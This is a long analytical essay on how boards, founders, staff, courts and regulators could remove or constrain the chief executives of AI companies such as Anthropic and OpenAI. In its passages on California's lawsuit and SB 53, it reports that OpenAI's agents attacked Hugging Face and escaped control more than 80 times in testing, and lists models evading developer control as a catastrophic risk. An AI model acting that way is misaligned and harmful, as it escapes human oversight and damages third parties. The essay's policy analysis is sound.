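With one seat empty, Amodei's side can therefore block a dismissal either by voting against it or by not attending. Staying away has the same effect as a vote against, even though it looks neutral. Bylaws could prevent most of this by excluding a chief executive from the count when the board votes on their dismissal.

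Before the listing, Anthropic's charter also let the chief executive break a tie on the board, unless he had a conflict of interest. Even if the listed company kept this rule, it would not affect the result above, because his own dismissal is a clear conflict and a tied motion fails anyway. But it would matter for other decisions. For example, if six directors split evenly on whether to delay a model, the chief executive could break the tie in favour of release. The trust can avoid both problems by filling its seats promptly, although it may need the committee or the staff to agree on the seat with the condition.

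A successful vote would still leave Amodei on the board, whereas Altman had to give up his board seat even when he came back to OpenAI. The founders' share elects Amodei as a director, and the trust has no power over that seat. He could attend meetings, question his successor and hear the directors' plans.

### What the founders could do next

The founders elect only three directors, so they could not reverse the dismissal by their own votes. Their power comes mainly from the work they do. They include Tom Brown, the head of computing, and Chris Olah, a leading researcher. The group left OpenAI together in 2020 to start Anthropic, and any director who voted to dismiss Amodei would have to take seriously the possibility that they would leave together again.

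However, a walkout would put the founders' voting power at risk. A founder can lose his or her place in the voting group by quitting, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause. If four others followed Amodei out, only two would be left, and the founders' majority would lapse 90 days later unless successors had taken the empty places. The founders therefore have a reason to stay and fight the board from inside the company. The wording also suggests that a chief executive whom the board dismissed without "cause" might keep his place and go on voting with the rest.

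Investors would have less immediate power than they had at OpenAI. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic, but their shares carry no general vote. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30. No supplier could therefore leave it short of cash within a week. Suppliers could do more harm over several years, because Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, almost all of it on computing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie part of its funding for this spending to revenue targets. A dismissal that drove customers away could therefore also cut off some of Anthropic's financing.

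### If the staff are loyal to the founders

A veto over one seat matters because the trust has only a one-seat majority. Without that seat, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven directors.

The staff vote could also help protect Amodei, but employees could not use it to remove him. It takes place when the nominating committee resists something the trust wants to do. Employees who admire him could use it to keep out a director likely to vote against him. If the staff are as attached to the founders as OpenAI's were to Altman, the vote gives the founders a second form of protection, with a stronger claim to being democratic than their special share.

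Suppose the trust has three directors who want to dismiss Amodei and needs a fourth. If it filled the seat then, everyone at the company could guess why. The staff vote on an obscure director would become a referendum on Amodei, both sides would have time to campaign, and the trust would lose any chance of surprise. It would do better to fill the seat in a quiet year with somebody stubborn, even without knowing how that person would vote on a dismissal. A director already in place can vote for a dismissal without asking the staff.

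The vote could still help a board that won it. OpenAI's directors had to guess whether employees would accept a successor. If Anthropic's staff publicly backed the trust's candidate during a dispute, managers would learn that most of their colleagues were not prepared to do whatever the founders wanted, which would make it safer for each manager to side with the board.

Employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, so those who follow a dismissed leader to a rival company can no longer vote. This is a weak deterrent, since the shares carry no claim on profits. The rule's main effect is that employees keep their votes while they threaten to leave and lose them only if they do.

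### Changing or dissolving the trust

A trust can protect directors only as long as nobody can easily change it. In 2023, the designers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust described terms that would let a large enough majority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' agreement, with the required majority growing over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the listing, argued from these terms that stockholders might be able to overrule or undo the trust.

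The charter itself gave them no such power. In October 2026, loops found that turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Any way around the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, criticized the secrecy on October 22. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus.

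Mowshowitz read the filing and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker describes changing the structure as very difficult because it needs substantial agreement among several parties. They can both be right, since outside investors would need the founders' help to change the structure, while founders with staff support could do it more easily. After a contested dismissal, those founders are also the people most likely to want to change it.

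The founders' share could make a high threshold easier to reach. If a change needs 75 percent of the general vote and the founders' share counts toward it, the founders supply 50.1 points and need only 24.9 of the Class A holders' 49.9, or about half. At a threshold of 85 percent, they would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes. A separate vote of the Class A holders, excluding the founders' own stock, would be a much better safeguard.

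Stockholders may also have less obvious ways to block a removal. Delaware law generally lets them amend a company's bylaws, and bylaws can raise the number of directors' votes needed for a decision. Unless the charter forbids such an amendment, holders of 50.1 percent could in principle require five votes out of seven to dismiss a chief executive. The trust would keep its four seats, but the directors in them could no longer dismiss the chief executive on their own.

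Changes like these would probably take weeks, whereas Altman returned in four days and Huang in eleven. But directors who expect the founders to change the rules afterward have less reason to act. According to KSL, if someone not committed to the mission gained control of the trust's share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public purpose. This requirement protects the wording of the purpose better than it protects any particular decision to enforce it.

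### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's structure looks simpler and stronger. Undertakings to state officials confirm the OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's directors. That power covers every seat and requires no staff vote.

A second board adds a check only to the extent that its members differ from those of the first. If the company's board refused to dismiss Altman, the Foundation could formally replace the company's directors with new ones who would dismiss him. But Fortune (2026) reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the people who had just refused to dismiss Altman would have to vote to remove themselves from that board for refusing.

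Two of the Foundation's directors are partial exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. They can hear and say things that someone who sits on both boards might not, but two people are too few to carry a vote.

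Kolter's safety committee can also require OpenAI to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, but this power does not let the committee dismiss anyone.

Fried, a critic quoted in Fortune, argues that OpenAI's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He thinks they are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, but he worries that they have too much freedom, because the structure has to work for decades and their successors may be less agreeable. That freedom is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a check on Altman, because the legal power to dismiss him has survived OpenAI's restructuring.

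The people who hold that power have changed. According to Fortune, Altman selected the current board, though Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss him in 2023, was still on it in the spring. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Giving most of the Foundation's board seats to people with no role at the company would address both concerns without requiring new legal powers.

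### When the leader holds the votes

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, an investor news feed. Meta's directors have the legal right to dismiss him as chief executive, but the removal would almost certainly not last without his consent, because he could use his majority to replace them with people who would reappoint him. Managers would know this from the start, so few would risk taking instructions from a successor.

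SpaceX closes the route one step earlier, because its directors cannot dismiss Elon Musk at all.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can then replace those people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A majority of directors, four of whom the trust elects | The trust for four seats, the founders for three |
| OpenAI | A majority of the company's directors | The Foundation, whose directors are mostly the same people |
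| Meta | A majority of directors | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Holders of the ten-vote shares | Nobody, since Musk owns most of these shares |

Anthropic's founders have a smaller majority than Musk or Zuckerberg, and they have to agree on how to use it. More importantly, their majority does not extend to the trust's four seats. If the founders had 50.1 percent of the vote on everything, including those seats, Anthropic would be in the same position as Meta, except that seven people would share the control Zuckerberg has alone.

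Adam Neumann had a majority of the votes at WeWork but still had to leave because the company was running out of money. Founders with voting control can be forced out when they need cash from people who want them gone. People worried about harm to outsiders have much less power to remove them. Mark Zuckerberg remained in charge of Meta even though, Ya Libnan reports, the company spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter.

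Special shares are also becoming normal. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. If the founders of a future AI company follow Zuckerberg's example, their board will be able to do little more than advise them.

### Proposals for other companies

Most proposals for strengthening boards either protect the legal right to remove a leader or change what managers and staff expect to happen after a removal. The second kind seems more directly relevant to how the contests at OpenAI and Nvidia ended.

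| Proposal | Effect on the right to remove | Effect on expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms for directors | Protects the directors who hold it | Small, because contests end in days |
| A successor named in advance | None | Large, if staff accept the person |
| Share sales that don't depend on the leader | None | Large where staff own valuable shares |
| Secret staff ballots | None, unless the result is binding | Could favor either side |
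| A safety body with its own budget | None | Moderate; some staff are sure to stay |

Once the founders' share has gone, Anthropic's board will have staggered terms, with directors divided into three groups serving three years each. With seven directors in groups of two, two and three, no one annual election can replace a majority. Staggered terms would slow a leader who was filling the board with allies a seat at a time, as in Svolik's account of rulers who gain power in small steps. They would not have helped OpenAI's or Nvidia's directors, who gave way without any election. They also protect bad directors, and would hamper a trust that wanted to replace passive directors quickly, unless the trust kept its right to remove them.

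Anthropic's staggered terms start only after the founders' votes are gone. That timing is a little strange for protecting a removal, because the founders' votes are the most likely to be used on a leader's behalf. KSL notes that staggered terms were once popular as a defense against hostile takeovers, which is probably the danger Anthropic had in mind.

Naming a successor in advance helps a removal hold only if managers already take instructions from that person. When Pakistan's prime minister dismissed his army chief in 1999, he had a replacement ready, but the officers refused to obey the replacement. A successor named in secret would do no better at an AI company. A deputy would need real authority over several parts of the business years before any removal. Leaders have a reason to resist this, since such a deputy could become a rival, as Asad's trouble with his brother Rifaat suggests.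 The board would therefore have to insist on the arrangement and choose the deputy itself.

A good successor would make it easier for managers to side with the board. The manager in the earlier example wanted the leader gone but feared reprisals, so she backed the board only if she gave it at least a 76 percent chance of winning. That threshold assumed a board victory was worth 6 points to her. If the board has no successor and she expects the company to lack direction, victory might be worth only 2 points, and the threshold rises to 86 percent. A convincing successor brings it back to 76 percent. If her contract also guarantees severance pay whoever wins, so that she loses 10 points instead of 20 when she backs a losing board, she needs only a 65 percent chance.

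**Share sales that don't depend on the leader.** Thrive Capital could suspend its purchase of OpenAI employees' shares because it had not yet committed to it. A company could instead require buyers to complete a sale whoever is chief executive, though they would want a discount. Suppose buyers see a 10 percent chance that the leader will go before the sale closes, and think the shares would then be worth a third less, which is about how much of Nvidia's value its investors seem to have attributed to Huang. A fair discount would be about 3.3 percent. An employee selling $2 million of shares would give up about $66,000, and a dismissed leader's allies could no longer tell her that the whole sale depended on his return.

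Of these changes, this one fits the coup evidence best because it addresses the commitment problems that De Bruin found prominent. A promise that investors made before any dispute would not depend on the word of directors who had just surprised everyone. A stock market listing partly serves the same purpose, since employees can sell to anyone once any restrictions on their shares end. They still bear the risk of a fall in the share price, however. Nvidia's had fallen by almost half from its peak by the last trading day before Huang returned.

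**Secret staff ballots.** Nvidia employees who opposed Huang's return would speak to a reporter only under false names. In a secret ballot they could have registered their opposition safely. Everyone would have learned the total at the same time when the company announced it, whereas coup plotters need to capture a radio station to inform everyone at once.

Staff ballots would work better as a routine, perhaps once a year, because calling one during a dispute warns the leader. The wording also matters. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees, of whom 400 want the leader to stay whatever happens, 350 want him gone, and 250 mainly want the company to hold together. Only the 350 are sure to say yes if the ballot asks whether the leader should go, but 600 might say yes if it asks whether they would keep working under a named successor. The second question is more useful to a board that wants to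 know whether a removal would hold.

If staff sincerely support the leader, a secret vote would only show the directors, more reliably than a public letter can, that they were likely to lose. That is useful to know before a dismissal, but a leader who wins 90 percent of a secret vote will be even harder to remove afterward.

A safety research group with its own budget and computing power, guaranteed for several years, could keep working through a crisis. It could also investigate for the directors, instead of leaving them to rely on one executive's screenshots, as OpenAI's directors did. Trustees could use the same help. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give its trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but a few part-time trustees can do little with a notice unless somebody can examine the model for them.

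The budget would have to be outside the leader's control, and the staff would have to believe that it was. A safety group would have a reason to stand by the board, much as a ruler's guards have a reason to fight, if it expected a returning leader to close it down. It would not have that reason if it expected the leader to win and forgive it.

Creating such a group could start a fight, as new security forces sometimes seem to do in states. A chief executive who saw the board building an independent center of power might try to replace the directors before the group was ready. The safest time to create it is when the company is being founded or raising money, while the leader still needs the directors' agreement and nobody is considering a dismissal.

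## Whether outside enforcement can support a board or staff

Trusts, staff ballots and protected budgets work only while people at the company respect them, and after a failed dismissal those people may be the leader's allies. The main argument for outside enforcement is therefore that an internal check lasts only if someone the leader cannot outvote, replace or hire is ready to enforce it. A court or regulator also doesn't need the company's employees to stay at work, and it loses nothing when the company's share price falls.

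Skeptics reply that outside bodies are slow, that companies can influence them, and that they may take the leader's side, as President Trump did at Nvidia. On company influence, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, after the technology industry lobbied them. But in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

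### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI made promises so that the attorneys general of Delaware and California would not object to its new corporate structure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Members of the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, but an attorney general can act for them against the nonprofit that controls it.

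The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the OpenAI Foundation to give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a loss of its power to appoint the company's directors. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. If Altman's allies took over the Foundation's board, they would still have to notify the state 21 days before signing away the Foundation's power over the company.

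The agreement also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Directors who dismissed a leader over safety could tell angry investors that the charter forbade them to weigh the share price. It is unclear whether a court would treat dismissing a chief executive as a safety issue, especially if the directors gave the executive's dishonesty as their reason.

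The memorandum does not deal directly with the chief executive. OpenAI does not have to notify California before it dismisses or rehires one, or before the Foundation's directors resign and choose their successors. OpenAI's directors gave way in 2023 by agreeing to such a change, so this could happen again without notice to California. Delaware does require advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover the replacement of most of a board.

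The memorandum may help a worried director most through its routine meetings. Members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. A director who answers questions at a scheduled meeting is doing what OpenAI agreed to, whereas phoning an attorney general in the middle of a dispute may look like plotting.

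Critics think California settled for too little. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Musk's lawsuit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). But Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the deal is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants.

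### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

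Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also wants each defendant found responsible to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one for each of a million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

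A lawsuit can give directors evidence they could not easily collect themselves, because the state can demand documents and question executives under oath. Directors who rely on that evidence don't have to expose a colleague. OpenAI's directors would have exposed Murati if they had published her screenshots.

So far, however, the state has struggled to get the evidence. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI had already committed in the memorandum to give the attorney general timely information about its operations. If the allegation is true, regular meetings and a written promise did not produce a full account of the incidents. The state also did not sue until almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, whereas Huang was out of office for only eleven days.

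The choice of defendants may discourage the directors from acting against Altman. In the same case, California sued both the company and the Foundation, which has the power to replace the company's board. If the Foundation's directors blamed Altman, they might strengthen the state's claims against the Foundation. The complaint names no executive, although it leaves room for up to 100 more defendants.

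Florida, by contrast, sued Altman personally along with OpenAI in June over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses both of ignoring safety warnings. Suing a leader personally could give him and the directors different interests, because the company might be better off settling without him.

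### Whom whistleblower law protects

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds protection for some employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. These "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and causing a death.

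SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

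The table shows how the two laws treat different disclosures. A disclosure is protected only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

| Who makes the disclosure | What it concerns | Who receives it | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, or someone in the company with authority over her or the power to investigate | Yes |
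| A covered employee | A catastrophic risk, with no violation | The attorney general, a federal authority, her superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate | Yes |
| Any other employee | A catastrophic risk, with no violation | Anyone | No |
| Any employee | Either | The press or a private safety group | Generally no |
| A contractor or outside evaluator | Either | Anyone | Generally no |

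The fourth row covers conversations with outside safety groups, such as those held by the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), said no law he knew of protected such disclosures and that probably none should. Bullock had no firm opinion on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers. Protecting every disclosure to a private group would make it hard for a company to keep any secret, but the present rule doesn't protect disclosures to evaluators like METR, who may understand a technical warning better than a state official would.

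It is unclear who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of a safety team. An engineer covered only under the broad reading would have to risk her job to learn whether the law protects her.

SB 53 makes it easier for a covered employee to win a retaliation case. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This burden matters because companies can usually offer another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior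 safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and gave an unrelated reason that she denies. The paper argues that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal, so it might keep an important witness at the company while the board decides what to do about the leader. State fines are a much weaker deterrent, since LawAI puts the maximum for retaliation at $10,000 per violation.

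### What the law gives directors

SB 53 requires large AI developers to run an internal channel for anonymous safety reports, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

In 2023 Sutskever relied on a disappearing email to reach the outside directors. Under SB 53, employees could get a complaint about a catastrophic risk to every director except the accused, without first learning which directors were sympathetic. But the chief executive would still see complaints that did not accuse him. LawAI also warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, and that the law does not explicitly stop them from trying.

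The law covers some of the conduct that worried OpenAI's directors. A large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can sue for it. If the framework requires a safety review and an executive learns that the company skipped it, the law protects her if she tells the state. It would usually not protect her if she reported that the chief executive had misled the board about his investments, unless he had also broken some other law.

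Even if people can report a danger safely, no one may act on the report. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. However, the office is hiring people who could understand such a report, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

In August 2026, Congress was still considering proposals for a federal AI whistleblower law. It could also weaken California's law, SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Individual members of Congress have mostly relied on publicity. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep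 OpenAI's pause on new models until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), but Altman was free to ignore them.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their safety work. In September 2026, Anthropic said it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models, as Nolan reports. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, six days inside the company. Critics said METR had too little time and access. For now, the companies decide how much these evaluators can see.

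An auditor could tell directors whether the company had carried out a safety review, so they would not have to choose between the chief executive's account and a rival executive's. But this depends on who hires the auditor and who receives the report. Since 2002, US law has made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's financial auditor, because an auditor who depends on the chief executive for work has a reason to be lenient. Safety auditors of AI companies will need the same arrangement to help a board judge its leader.

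California is moving more slowly. In September 2026, the governor signed two laws that set criteria for independent organizations that check AI systems and require a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry association objected that the state was creating its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

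### How an outside finding changes what managers do

Legal protection and a public finding can work together. The manager in the earlier example, who stood to lose 20 points if she backed a losing board, sided with the board only if she thought it had at least a 76 percent chance of winning. Suppose she has reported a safety violation and thinks the board has a 60 percent chance.

- If whistleblower law cuts her possible loss from 20 points to 10, her threshold falls to 65 percent. She still sides with the leader.
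- If an auditor publicly confirms the violation and she raises the board's chance to 70 percent, she is still below her original threshold of 76 percent.
- If both happen, 70 percent is above 65 percent, and she backs the board.

A public finding can change many managers' choices at once, because each knows the others have read it. But whistleblower law protects a manager only for reporting, so it would not protect a colleague who reported nothing and took instructions from the board's chosen successor.

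Much of the information reported under SB 53 will also be confidential. The public cannot obtain employees' reports to the state or companies' reports of critical incidents through a records request, and the state's yearly summaries will be anonymous and combined. This protects the people who report, but a manager who knows of one complaint may never learn that twenty colleagues made the same one. An auditor's public summary or a lawsuit is much better at showing managers that colleagues share their concerns.

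An outside finding can also help the leader. If an auditor certifies that a model is safe, directors who want to dismiss the chief executive over that model will have more trouble persuading staff, even if the directors know something the auditor missed.

### How British regulators forced out the head of Barclays

Bank regulators have much more influence over who runs a company. In June 2012, the British bank Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million to British and American authorities because its staff had tried to manipulate Libor, an interest rate used to price loans around the world. Its chief executive, Bob Diamond, intended to stay, and the chairman, Marcus Agius, announced his own resignation instead on July 2.

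In April Adair Turner, who chaired the Financial Services Authority, had already written to Agius with concerns about a pattern of aggressive behavior at Barclays. On the evening of July 2, Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, met Agius and another senior director and told them that Diamond had lost the regulators' support. Diamond resigned the next morning and did not return. Agius stayed on to lead the search for a successor, and at the end of August Barclays promoted Antony Jenkins, the head of its retail business.

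King had no legal power to dismiss Diamond. Anyone who ran a British bank needed the Financial Services Authority's approval, which it could withdraw if it judged them unfit, but it did not have to do so. The directors of Barclays knew that a bank needs its regulators' cooperation every day, and they knew that investors and staff understood this too. The regulators could also rely on a broad concern about the bank's culture, whereas OpenAI's directors struggled to explain a pattern of behavior to people who had not seen it.

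The approval rule also limited where a dismissed leader could go. If another British bank had offered to hire Diamond and his team, it would have needed the same authority's approval to put him in charge. Microsoft needed nobody's approval to offer Altman a new laboratory in 2023, and a similar rule for AI companies would have made that offer much less useful to him.

Barclays is only one case, and the regulators there pushed a reluctant board instead of defending one that had already acted. Diamond had not founded Barclays, which had just admitted serious misconduct. King's private message also uncomfortably resembles Trump's intervention at Nvidia, because in both cases an official with no vote on the board changed who ran the company without a hearing or a published decision.

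### Powers that no US authority has over AI leaders

US banking law gives regulators formal powers of this kind. For example, they can remove a bank's chief executive for unsafe practices that caused harm, if the executive showed a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The table compares these powers with what authorities can do about an AI company's leader on safety grounds.

| Power | Head of a US bank | Head of a US AI company |
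|---|---|---|
| Suspend the leader during an investigation | Federal banking regulators | Nobody |
| Remove the leader for running the company dangerously | Federal banking regulators | Nobody |
| Bar the leader from the rest of the industry | Federal banking regulators | Nobody |
| Reject a proposed successor | Federal banking regulators, if the bank is in trouble | Nobody |

The Securities and Exchange Commission can also ask a judge to bar someone who committed securities fraud from running a listed company. An attorney general might ask a court to remove nonprofit directors who betrayed a charity's purpose. Musk asked for Altman's removal on similar grounds, but the case ended on a question of timing, so the judge never had to decide whether to remove him.

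No authority can order an AI company to keep a dismissed leader out, or stop an investor from hiring the leader and the staff together. Giving officials such powers to deal with reckless leaders would be risky, because a government could also use them to threaten a cautious leader who refused to build something it wanted.

A narrower rule could require a company to give an attorney general 21 days' notice before rehiring a leader its board had dismissed over safety. OpenAI already accepts the same delay for changes to its mission. Directors would have time to publish their evidence, and an auditor could begin checking it. But staff could still leave during those three weeks, so the rule would help only if enough of them were willing to wait.
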